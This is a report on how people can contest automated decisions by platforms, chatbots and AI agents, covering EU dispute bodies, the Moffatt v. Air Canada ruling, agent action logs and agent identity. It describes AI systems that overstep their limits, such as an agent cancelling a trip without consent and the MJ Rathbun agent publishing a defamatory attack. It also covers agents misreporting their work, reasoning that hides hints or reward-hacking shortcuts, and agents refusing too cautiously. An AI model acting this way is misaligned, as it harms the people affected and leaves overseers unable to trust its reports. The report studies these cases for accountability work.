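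Rulings can reveal a pattern even when platforms ignore them. The Slovak group digiQ sent the Centre posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others. Reviewers overturned the platforms' decisions in 84 per cent of the cases they could examine. Most of the posts had either got past automated filters or never been assessed, which suggests that moderation in Slovak is weak. The Centre rules only on individual posts, but it passed such cases to the Commission for a report on systemic risks. Australia's tribunal had no comparable way to bring its rulings on income averaging to public attention.

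### Who should pay

All eleven certified bodies are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this rewards the number of disputes rather than their quality. They work with a group of platforms on dispute settlement, so they have seen the costs mainly from the platforms' side. CCIA, a technology industry association, had already asked for guidance on fees and safeguards against abuse in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024).

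Sullivan and colleagues cite an experiment that helped shape the law. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had participants play a game that imitated content moderation. Platforms in the game made more accurate decisions when users could take disputes to an outside body. But users had to pay a significant fee to complain. If the complaint succeeded, the platform refunded the fee and paid the body. The body's decision was binding.

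The final DSA dropped the binding decisions and made the user's fee optional and nominal. Competition then removed the fee, because users choose their dispute body and one that charges will lose cases to one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Hungary's body abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

The arrangement affects a platform's incentives. Suppose a body charges €100 per dispute, and two users dispute removals, one correct and one mistaken. The platform pays €100 under the rules of the experiment, for the mistaken removal, and €200 under current practice. Because current practice charges the platform the same fee whether it wins or loses, better decisions save it money only if people dispute mistakes more often than correct decisions.

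Dispute settlement bodies may have an incentive to rule for users, since doing so could attract more users and so more fees. The companies in the WISeR pilot have the opposite incentive, because they earn money by refusing treatment. But Appeals Centre Europe doesn't always side with complainants. In the year to March 2026, it upheld the platform's decision in 69 per cent of the disputes it reviewed about alleged misinformation left online, and in about two-thirds of those it reviewed about suspensions.

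A refundable €10 deposit would discourage some hopeless complaints. It might also have discouraged the photographer, who couldn't be sure of getting the money back or of Meta accepting the result. There is little evidence of abuse so far. The Centre rejects about half of all disputes as ineligible, mostly because users don't know what it covers or leave out information. When reviewers see the content, users usually win. Bulk filing isn't necessarily abuse either. One organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments after a football match, and reviewers agreed with it in all 20 cases they had examined.

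The DSA also has narrower safeguards that target abuse without charging everyone else. A platform can stop processing complaints from someone who keeps filing obviously unfounded ones, after a warning, and a user who clearly acts in bad faith may have to cover the platform's costs. By making complaints easier to write, AI could strengthen the case for a deposit, but the experiment doesn't show that a deposit alone would improve decisions, because the rulings in the experiment were binding. Sullivan and colleagues call for new empirical research, and a regulator could arrange it by having a few bodies charge randomly chosen users a small refundable fee.

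### Feeling fairly treated and getting a correct result

Fiala and Husovec measured accuracy, whereas most other research on reasons and appeals is about how people feel or what they do next. An early survey by Sarah Myers West, published in 2018, covered 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), many of those who appealed had trouble with the process. Platforms often gave them no instructions, and some never got an answer.

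On Reddit, volunteer moderators and their bots remove posts. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. Thirty-seven per cent didn't understand why their post had been removed, and only 18 per cent thought the removal appropriate. Users who received an explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair and to consider posting again. A companion study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explanations reduced the odds of another removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

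This result is encouraging for anyone who wants software to write reasons. But moderators may have explained removals mainly to users who had made honest mistakes and would have followed the rules better anyway. Fewer later removals show that people learned the rules, which is a form of recourse, but not that the first removal was right.

Appeals have had less consistent effects. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, 2020) describes an online experiment that compared several designs for appealing automated moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants challenged the decision itself, but they also objected to automation, inconsistent enforcement and content moderation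 in general, which are objections that a form for disputing one post can't resolve.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) got a different result with 267 participants and an imaginary loan application. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight improved either perception. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why contesting helped only in the second. One possible explanation is that people expect a bank to reconsider a loan but doubt that Facebook will reconsider a post.

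More recent work suggests that explanations for removals also affect other users who see them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, analysed 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users in two Reddit communities. Users who saw explanations of other people's removals later posted and interacted more than similar users who hadn't. A platform may therefore benefit from publishing its reasons, though increased posting doesn't show that its decisions are correct.

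None of these perception studies tested whether explanations or appeals corrected mistakes. If a platform wrongly removes 100 photos and then improves its message, 40 of the photographers might feel fairly treated instead of 20, but all 100 photos would still be missing. The better message could even do harm if satisfied users stop appealing. A user who rightly loses an appeal, meanwhile, may never think the process was fair. Yurrita and colleagues found no effect of human oversight on perceptions, but this is not a reason to drop human review, which exists mainly to catch errors.

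An organisation should therefore measure the two separately. It can ask people whether they understood the reason and were able to answer it, ideally before they learn the result of their appeal. To measure accuracy, it can check a random sample of removals, as an insurer could with refusals. It has to keep the removed posts to do this, at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

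## What a customer-service agent's record must show

Outside reviewers often couldn't judge an account suspension because only the platform had the post that led to it. Customers face a similar problem when they dispute what a company's chatbot or agent did. The company holds the logs, and the customer may have kept no copy of the conversation, though in the best-known case so far the customer had taken a screenshot.

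### Jake Moffatt's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The reply also linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that nobody could claim the discount after travelling.

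Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, applied for the discount on 17 November and spent the next few months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused to pay, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

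Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust its other web pages more than its chatbot, or check one against the other. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's advice.

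Air Canada lost two further points because it produced no documents. It claimed that its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, protected it, but never supplied the text, so Rivers rejected the defence. It also denied Moffatt's figures without saying what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers therefore accepted the C$380 each way that Moffatt said an employee had quoted by phone. He explained that when a party fails to provide relevant evidence without a good reason, an adjudicator may assume the evidence would have hurt its case.

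Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The ruling lists every fare, tax and charge, so anyone can check the damages and find two errors. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36 in total, but Rivers used C$1,630.36. He also put the discounted outbound flight at C$474.23, although its parts add up to C$464.23. Together, the errors reduced Moffatt's damages by C$20, and nobody could have spotted them if the ruling had given only the total.

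More than two years later, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still treated Moffatt's case as the point when companies' liability for their chatbots became clear. But the case offers little guidance on what records a company should keep. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need to know, because the airline had already conceded that the words in the screenshot were misleading.

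### When the software does the booking

Air Canada's chatbot gave advice, and Moffatt bought the tickets. An agent can buy or cancel a ticket itself, so a screenshot of the conversation may leave out the most important step. SmartCustomer, a consumer website, describes a reviewer's complaint that an AI cancelled a non-refundable $650 trip without the customer's consent. The booking site's $50 travel insurance fell far short of covering the loss. Another reviewer reported paying $300 to cancel an AI's mistake.

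These are customers' accounts, and they are much weaker evidence than a tribunal's findings. The agent might have mistaken a question about cancelling for a request to cancel, the customer might have said yes to a prompt as vague as "Shall I go ahead?", or the airline might have cancelled the flight and left the agent to pass on the news. The customer could honestly give the same account in all three cases, so only the company's records could show which one happened. Often no employee will remember the conversation. At Booking.com, for example, the British consumer organisation Which? says a bot now handles the first contact for most queries.

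The records also need to show what the agent was allowed to do. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies agency law's distinction between actual and apparent authority to Moffatt's case. A chatbot's actual authority comes from the scripts and protocols that the company gives it. Its apparent authority comes from what the company leads a reasonable customer to believe, for example by putting its brand on the chatbot and giving it an official customer-service role. A customer could therefore have a good claim to a refund that the agent promised against its instructions. To resolve such a dispute, a reviewer needs both the agent's permissions and the screens the customer saw.

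### One refused refund, step by step

The shop's agent refused the customer with the cracked kettle a $30 refund because the courier had logged the parcel as intact. Suppose she had attached her photograph to her first message, and an employee opens the case two months later. The table shows what the employee would need to reconstruct the refusal.

| Step | What the shop must have saved | A mistake this could reveal |
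|---|---|---|
| The customer describes the crack and attaches a photograph | Her original message and the image file, with times | The agent worked from a summary that left out the photograph |
| The agent starts with the shop's standing instructions | The exact instructions, the model's version and its settings | An edit that morning had removed an exception for photographs |
| The agent searches the shop's policies | The search, the passage it returned and the policy's version | The agent used last year's policy |
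| The agent looks up the order and the courier's log, and tries to open the photograph | Every command and its full result, including errors | The agent checked the wrong parcel, or the image never opened |
| The agent refuses the refund and closes the request | The action, the permission that allowed it and any approval or check | The agent had permission to close only requests below $25 |
| The agent writes to the customer | The message as she received it | The message gives a different reason from the one in the log |

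Suppose the image failed to open, but the agent still wrote, "We have reviewed your photo." An employee who read only the conversation would assume that the agent had weighed the photo against the courier's log and relied on the log. The tool results show that the agent never examined the photo. The employee can then open the photo, see the crack and issue the refund in a couple of minutes.

The shop has to copy the policy text into the record, because a link will open the current policy, which may have changed since the refund was refused. The record also needs the exact model version, because a product name that always points to the vendor's newest release won't identify the model that made the decision. After Air Canada updated its chatbot, asking it Moffatt's question again might well have produced the right answer, but that wouldn't have shown what it originally told Moffatt.

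If the shop has saved all the inputs and versions, it can also rerun the case with simulated tools, so that the agent doesn't send the customer another refusal. One rerun proves little because a model's output varies. But if the agent refuses the refund in 46 of 50 reruns with the broken image and in 4 of 50 when the image opens, the broken image very probably decided the case. Reruns are still only evidence of how the agent tends to behave, and the shop can't do them if the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model by the time anyone complains.

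The software around the model should write the record, because it carries out the model's commands and receives the results. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this software the harness and points out that a system which acts may also generate the explanation and checks that justify its action. If the kettle agent kept its own log, it might record that it had reviewed the photograph even if it had not.

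### What developers publish about their agents

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents to see how much of an action a reader could reconstruct. They used 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and engineering notes. For each document they recorded whether it clearly described a series of functions. Six of them matter most here:

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
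|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoints before important actions | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Checks independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The only clear account of how to contest an action came from general work on contestable AI rather than a description of a working agent. Documents rated "partial" often mentioned human review or feedback without specifying when the review happened or whether the affected person could get a reasoned response. Shi and DiFranzo didn't count merely retrying the same task as recovery. Retrying helps if a web page fails to load, but if the agent has refunded the wrong customer, a second attempt may make things worse.

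These counts can't show how many agents in use lack an appeal route. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. One person did most of the coding, and the paper reports no independent check. Researchers also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a paper, and a shop might explain its own in its terms of sale. The other 17 sources showed the same pattern, though. Traces were clear in nine of them, and a way to contest an action was clear in one. An organisation that builds its agent from published designs will find plenty of guidance on logging but will have to work out most of the appeal process itself.

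For airline and retail agents, Shi and DiFranzo recommend a checkpoint just before any purchase, cancellation or refund. It should show the customer the exact itinerary or order, the final price and any restrictions, since "shall I proceed?" may be too vague. A separate check should compare the action with the company's actual prices and policies, without relying on the agent's summary of them. A saved copy of what the customer was shown at such a checkpoint would probably have settled the dispute over the $650 trip. She would have a weak case if she had approved a cancellation marked "no refund", but if she was never shown those terms, the company would struggle to show that she had agreed.

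### Can the agent explain itself?

Having the agent write down its reasons might save the shop much of this work, but only if those reasons are faithful, meaning they include whatever caused the decision. Many models already write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that reasoning is unfaithful, an employee could read a sensible account of the kettle decision and miss what caused it.

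Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports this test on 12 publicly downloadable reasoning models. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. In an earlier test that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only 25 per cent of the time.

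Young also compared the models' reasoning with the final answers that users read. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. The customer's refusal letter is like the final answer. If an employee had typed "probable fraudster" into her file, the agent might mention that note in its reasoning but cite only the courier's log in the letter.

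Exam questions differ greatly from refund requests, and developers have released stronger models since. The exact percentages also depend on how researchers classify the reasoning. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model may respond differently each time.

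*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested poker-playing agents built on three families of models and found a different weakness. The agents almost always carried out their stated decisions, but those decisions often didn't follow from their stated reasoning. When an agent misapplied a rule it had just restated, it erred on the side of caution 99.5 per cent of the time. A refund agent with the same tendency could quote the policy correctly and then refuse a claim that the policy covers. An employee could catch this by applying the quoted policy to the facts.

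Other research suggests that an agent's reasoning sometimes has little effect on its answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) altered an agent's reasoning about global warming so that it began by denying that humans were changing the climate, and the agent still reached almost the same final answer. This was only one example, and the model had presumably seen the usual answer many times. *TriEx* (2026) found more after-the-fact rationalisation in games as the situation became more complex, so an agent's reasons may be least reliable in complex disputes, where reviewers most need them.

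*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped an observer predict its behaviour and contained information that the observer could not get from the model's inputs and outputs alone. But some explanations were highly misleading. An agent's written reasoning is therefore worth saving, because it may contain a lead, such as a mention of the fraud note. A reviewer should check that lead against the tool results.

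### Shortcuts that disappeared from the reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported a training error that had made a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work on its new model. Developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model can sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In the training run Google examined, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work.

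Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

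If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end. The unmentioned ones would have gone from

1,000 × 0.112 = 112 to 1,260 × 0.364 ≈ 459

or about four times as many. This was a small training run that Google didn't use for any product. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

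A shop could make a similar mistake. Suppose its managers notice the agent writing that a customer "complains a lot" before refusing her a refund. If they train the agent to stop writing such remarks, the remarks may disappear from the logs while the customer's complaints still count against her. Withholding her complaint history from the agent would be safer. The record of inputs would then show that the agent never received it, which is much better evidence that her complaints didn't affect the decision than the absence of such remarks.

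### Reasons given at the time and reasons given later

An explanation that the agent writes after the customer complains is weaker still. If it gave a new ground for the refusal, the *Chenery* rule would stop an American public authority from relying on it. By then, the agent may also be running on a newer model and have only the log to work from. It can produce a plausible reason from that log, as could an employee who had never seen the case.

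The rule is less strict in private disputes. Rivers didn't object to Air Canada citing its tariff during the case, but he rejected the argument because the airline hadn't produced the tariff's text. A shop that wants its customers to know what they have to answer would have to adopt the stricter rule voluntarily.

The shop should be held to the reason in its first message, even though that reason may not have driven the model. The employee's first task is to decide whether the refusal was justified, which doesn't depend on what went on inside the model. She can check whether the policy lets the courier's log decide the matter and whether the log is about the right parcel. If either answer is no, the refusal is unjustified, even if the agent reported its reasoning faithfully. A reviewer can likewise test the grounds a human official gives, even though officials don't always know or admit their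 real motives.

The real cause of a refusal matters when a valid reason hides an unacceptable one. Suppose the shop's policy lets the agent refuse damage claims made after 30 days or make exceptions. The agent refuses 90 per cent of late claims from customers who write in broken English and 40 per cent of those from everyone else. Every refusal letter gives a true and permitted reason, and no single record would reveal the problem. The shop could find it by comparing many records, provided it had kept records of approved late claims as well as refused ones. It could also rerun some of the claims with the English corrected to see whether the decisions changed.

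### The costs of keeping everything

A full record can contain far more than a dispute needs. Moffatt sent Air Canada a death certificate, and the kettle customer's photograph might show her child in the background. If the software copies every tool result into the log, these files may reach developers who only want to know why a command failed. The shop can store each file once, restrict who opens it and put a reference in the log. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving developers, auditors and customers different views of the same record, linked by one identifier so that the views stay consistent. Only 9 of their 63 documents dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance.

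Logs also record what employees do when an agent passes a case to them. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues showing that records kept for accountability can increase surveillance at work and provoke resistance. A customer needs to know that a competent person reviewed her photograph and could have overturned the refusal, but she doesn't need a log of that person's keystrokes or breaks. If managers use the records to set speed targets, employees may spend less time on difficult cases, which would make the reviews worse.

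Storing the records is easier than reading them. Suppose a shop handles a million requests a year and saves 2 megabytes for each, mostly photographs. Storing the year's 2,000 gigabytes would cost $40 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. If customers contest 1 per cent of the requests and an employee spends ten minutes reading each contested record, the reading will take almost 1,700 hours a year. A one-page summary would help, but the agent shouldn't write it, since it might repeat the claim that it had reviewed the photograph. Ordinary software can fill in the summary from the log and link to the full entries.

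The shop also has to decide how long to keep the records. It shouldn't keep customers' data forever, but customers need time to discover a mistake and complain. Moffatt emailed the screenshot to Air Canada 86 days after the conversation, and the tribunal ruled about a year later. A company that deleted every log after 30 days would have lost its own copy before the email arrived. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting different limits for different kinds of action and preserving the relevant evidence once a dispute begins. For a refund, the shop could suspend deletion as soon as the customer makes a claim. In Moffatt's case, that would have been six days after the conversation with the chatbot, when Moffatt first applied for the discount.

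## People an agent affects without dealing with them

Someone affected by an agent they have never dealt with may have none of the advantages Jake Moffatt had in his case against Air Canada: a screenshot, a contract with the company, and knowledge of whom to sue. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a software volunteer who had refused its code, and he could not find out who was running the agent.

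### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Poor AI-written submissions took up so much of the volunteers' time that the project began requiring a human who understood the code to take part in every submission. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes how an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a small change and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

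The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that used his full name. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent also linked to the post in the discussion of the refused code, so Shambaugh at least found out about it. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the case the next day, identifies the account as crabby-rathbun and the submission as request 31132, and quotes the comment containing the link.

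The agent's one fair complaint was that Shambaugh had refused the code because of who wrote it. He later explained that he had set the task aside for beginners to learn on. The maintainers also discussed the change itself and decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could simply switch it off. Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To prove ownership without revealing their name, they would send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts, showing that they controlled it.

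Six days after the attack, someone came forward as the agent's operator and showed control of its blog by posting on it. The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, they had told the agent to blog frequently and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

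The operator appears to have been one private person rather than an organisation, though this depends on an anonymous statement. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. His main evidence is that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but pointed out that an operator could easily have prompted it.

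### An apology that left the attack online

The agent soon published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The operator, who kept the agent running until they came forward, said they had told it only to "act more professional". Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account then went quiet. He also asked GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted the account, not to delete it, because that would have destroyed the public record.

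Shambaugh's main remedy was his own blog post, which he started writing the day the attack appeared. It only partly worked, since about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. A correction at the top of that post would have reached those readers, whereas a separate apology or rebuttal could easily miss them.

Shambaugh got a better correction from the news site Ars Technica, which had covered the story using quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh still wanted the text restored with a specific reason for the retraction, but he knew whom to ask, and the site had a reputation to protect.

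### When an organisation runs the agent

Sage, a non-profit, runs AI Village, where agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals in public. On Christmas Day 2025, their goal was to do random acts of kindness. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) traces how one agent found the email address of Pike, a well-known programmer, in a public code record and sent him a thank-you note, which made him furious.

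Pike got much more help than Shambaugh, even though an unwanted thank-you note does far less harm than a public attack. The email to Pike named the project and gave its web address. Sage had published the agents' transcripts, so Willison could reconstruct minute by minute how the message came about. One of the project's creators replied in public and told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, though he conceded that Sage should probably have told them earlier. The previous month, Sage had reported that its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of which contained errors.

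Amazon's Buy for Me agent, which lets customers order from other shops' websites without leaving Amazon's app, has affected some of those shops' businesses. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reports that five merchants found their products on Amazon without their consent. Angie Chua, who sells stationery, noticed orders from addresses ending in buyforme.amazon, some for things she no longer sold. Amazon's listing for one of her stickers showed a pair of trousers. Amanda Stewart, who sells children's clothes, learned from Chua's Instagram video that Amazon had listed her 4,000 products. One of her suppliers, which bans sales on Amazon, then complained to her.

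Amazon replied that the feature brings small businesses extra sales and that any of them can opt out by email. Some merchants might well be pleased, though Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes a stationery seller who did not mind the new customers until they began to complain. Merchants can opt out of the feature only if they know about it, and by November 2025 it covered more than 500,000 products, up from 65,000, according to GeekWire. Even after Chua opted out, incomplete listings with keywords from her products stayed on the site. Amazon demands more from other companies, saying that their shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about taking part.

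OpenAI has shown that a company can notify many outsiders. By 26 September 2026 it had told more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that most of the activity the company had reviewed was routine reading of public pages. OpenAI added that a notification does not mean a security incident occurred, so a company can evidently give notice without admitting fault.

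These notices depended on OpenAI examining its own agents' activity. Transluce, an independent research lab, found more cases of agents misusing government websites, but could not clearly attribute some of those cases to OpenAI. The agencies affected by the unattributed cases don't know whose logs to ask for.

### What an outsider lacks

The courier's driver in the kettle example could face all of these gaps at once. Suppose the shop's agent emails the courier firm to say that he broke the kettle, and the firm gives him fewer shifts. Nobody notifies him, so he may never learn why. If his manager mentions the email, he has no reference number to help the shop find it among a million others. The signature may name a chatbot instead of the company responsible. Even if he identifies the shop, its complaints page may require him to log in and select an order, which he can't do because he has no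 account and ordered nothing.

He has no contract with the shop either. He doesn't need one to sue for defamation, but he would have to prove what the agent wrote, and the lawsuit could easily cost more than the pay he lost from the missed shifts. In the European Union he could ask the shop for the personal data it holds about him, because that right isn't limited to customers, but he would need to know which shop to ask.

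The shop may have a perfect action trace. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an outsider may need only a small part of it: the action that involved him, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a way to get it corrected. The shop could put most of this at the bottom of every email its agent sends. That would help the firm that received the email, but the driver would still depend on his manager to pass the information on.

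### Identifiers for agents

Websites usually record each action under an account or a token (a string of characters that a program presents to gain access). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* points out that such records assume an identifiable human took each action. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) adds that a token normally identifies a user or device and can't be used to recognise the same agent on another service. An agent can state its AI system's name, but an attacker could copy it. The paper discusses giving each instance, or running copy of a system, its own identifier, so that people could complain about a particular instance and investigators could tell whether someone had hijacked it.

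An identifier by itself proves only that two actions carried the same label. If it is tied to a secret cryptographic key, it can prove that whoever held the key took both actions, but not who that was. Shambaugh already had an identifier of sorts. He knew the account's name and could follow its public activity for days, but nothing connected the account to a person.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes "thin" identification, which links an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which tells AI entities apart. Thick identification is difficult because agents can copy themselves, split and merge. Outsiders mostly need thin identification. The driver doesn't care which of the shop's 50 running copies of the agent wrote the email, as long as the shop is responsible for all of them.

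An identifier also has to name the organization responsible for the agent. Sage's agent signed its email to Pike with the name of its model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw several people blame Anthropic, which makes the model but had nothing to do with the project.

### Signed delegation

A signed delegation is meant to supply the missing link by recording who authorised an agent to do what. Tobin South and colleagues proposed a version in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. A scheme of this kind could have worked as follows for MJ Rathbun:

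1. An identity provider checks who the operator is and vouches for their key.
2. The operator signs a statement that this agent may submit code to matplotlib and comment on its own submissions until 1 March.
3. The agent presents the statement whenever it acts, and the website checks the signature. If anyone has changed a single word, the check fails.
4. The operator can cancel the statement, after which websites that check it will refuse the agent.

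The signature proves that the holder of the operator's key approved those exact words. It can't prove that nobody stole the key, or that the operator foresaw what the agent would do. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog frequently and respond as it liked, so an honest delegation would have covered writing blog posts, and the attack might have passed every check. But Shambaugh could have shown that an identified person had granted the agent this broad authority, which would have made it much harder for that person to disown the attack.

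The scheme also relies on websites turning away agents that present no delegation. Someone who wants to avoid responsibility can give an agent an ordinary account and let it pass for a person.

By late 2026, outsiders could not yet rely on identifiers or delegations. Shambaugh, Pike and the merchants had to work with account names, email addresses and public logs. Companies may use signed delegation within their own systems, but outsiders cannot check it. In mid-2026, US legislators were still proposing to settle which standards to use. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes S. 5051, a Senate bill under which the federal standards institute, NIST, would identify open protocols for delegation and agent identity, or develop standards where none exist.

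### A purchase disputed by a merchant

Payments have a more specific version of signed delegation. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses mandates, which are signed records of what a customer has allowed and what a shop has offered.

Sammy Gorin, an artist and one of the merchants in Modern Retail's report, keeps her wholesale prices on password-protected pages because approved shops buy from her at a discount and without sales tax. She found that she could use Buy for Me to order a product from those pages. Suppose a shop like hers has adopted Google's protocol, and a customer's agent orders 12 cards at the wholesale price of $2.50 each. The retail price is $5, so the shop receives $30 instead of $60 and disputes the sale.

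| Mandate | What it would record here | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate, signed by the customer in advance | She wants 12 greeting cards for up to $40 | Whether she knew the price was for trade buyers only |
| Cart mandate, signed by the shop and, if she is present, by the customer | 12 cards at $2.50, total $30 | Whether the shop meant to offer her that price |
| Payment mandate, passed to the card network and bank | An agent took part, and whether the customer was present | How the agent reached the wholesale page |

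The mandates would mostly help the customer. She authorised up to $40, and the shop's own software signed an offer of $30. To win, the shop would need its server logs and the agent's action trace to show that the agent had got past the shop's password. If the customer had instead denied ordering the cards, her signature would have helped the shop.

Mandates would have done much less for the merchants on Amazon, who complained that they had never agreed to take part. A shop that hasn't adopted the protocol has signed no offer. Even a perfect record of a customer's consent doesn't show whether the merchant consented, or whether a supplier whose contract bans sales on Amazon did. Google's list of supporters shows that the payments industry is interested, but not how many purchases now carry a mandate.

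### Traceability and the safety of operators

If Shambaugh had been able to trace the agent, he might have reached its operator within hours instead of six days. He wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators liable, and that require platforms to enforce both. But when he found clues to the operator's location, he kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

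He was right to be careful, because a public register of operators would expose people to harassment whenever an agent misbehaved, and sometimes when it had done nothing wrong. The people who blamed Anthropic for the email to Pike could as easily have blamed an individual. A government could also use the register to find out who runs an agent that publishes criticism of it.

AI Frontiers, a newsletter, argues that agent identifiers should collect limited data, with clear rules on who may use it and for what. A platform or identity provider could, for example, keep the operator's name private and publish only a reference number and a contact route. Anyone the agent harmed could write to the operator through the platform, which would suspend the agent if nobody replied within, say, three days. A court could order the platform to reveal the name if the harm was serious. The stored names would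 still attract hackers. People could also file false complaints to get an agent suspended, so the platform would need to check complaints before acting on them.

Organisations have a much weaker claim to anonymity. Amazon and Sage can name themselves in every message their agents send without exposing anyone's home address, though individual employees may still need protection.

Shambaugh also did not need the operator's name to get the attack corrected. GitHub hosted the agent's blog, so it could have attached a warning to the post or removed it. European law already requires hosting companies to consider reports of illegal content, whoever posted it.

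## Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions

Scott Shambaugh had no set procedure for challenging the agent's attack on him, so he depended on the goodwill of an anonymous operator. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, creates a procedure for some automated decisions, chiefly those about jobs, homes, loans and public benefits. From 1 January 2027, an organisation that uses software to refuse someone must tell them so, explain how to correct false data and, within limits, have a person review their case.

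### The act it replaced

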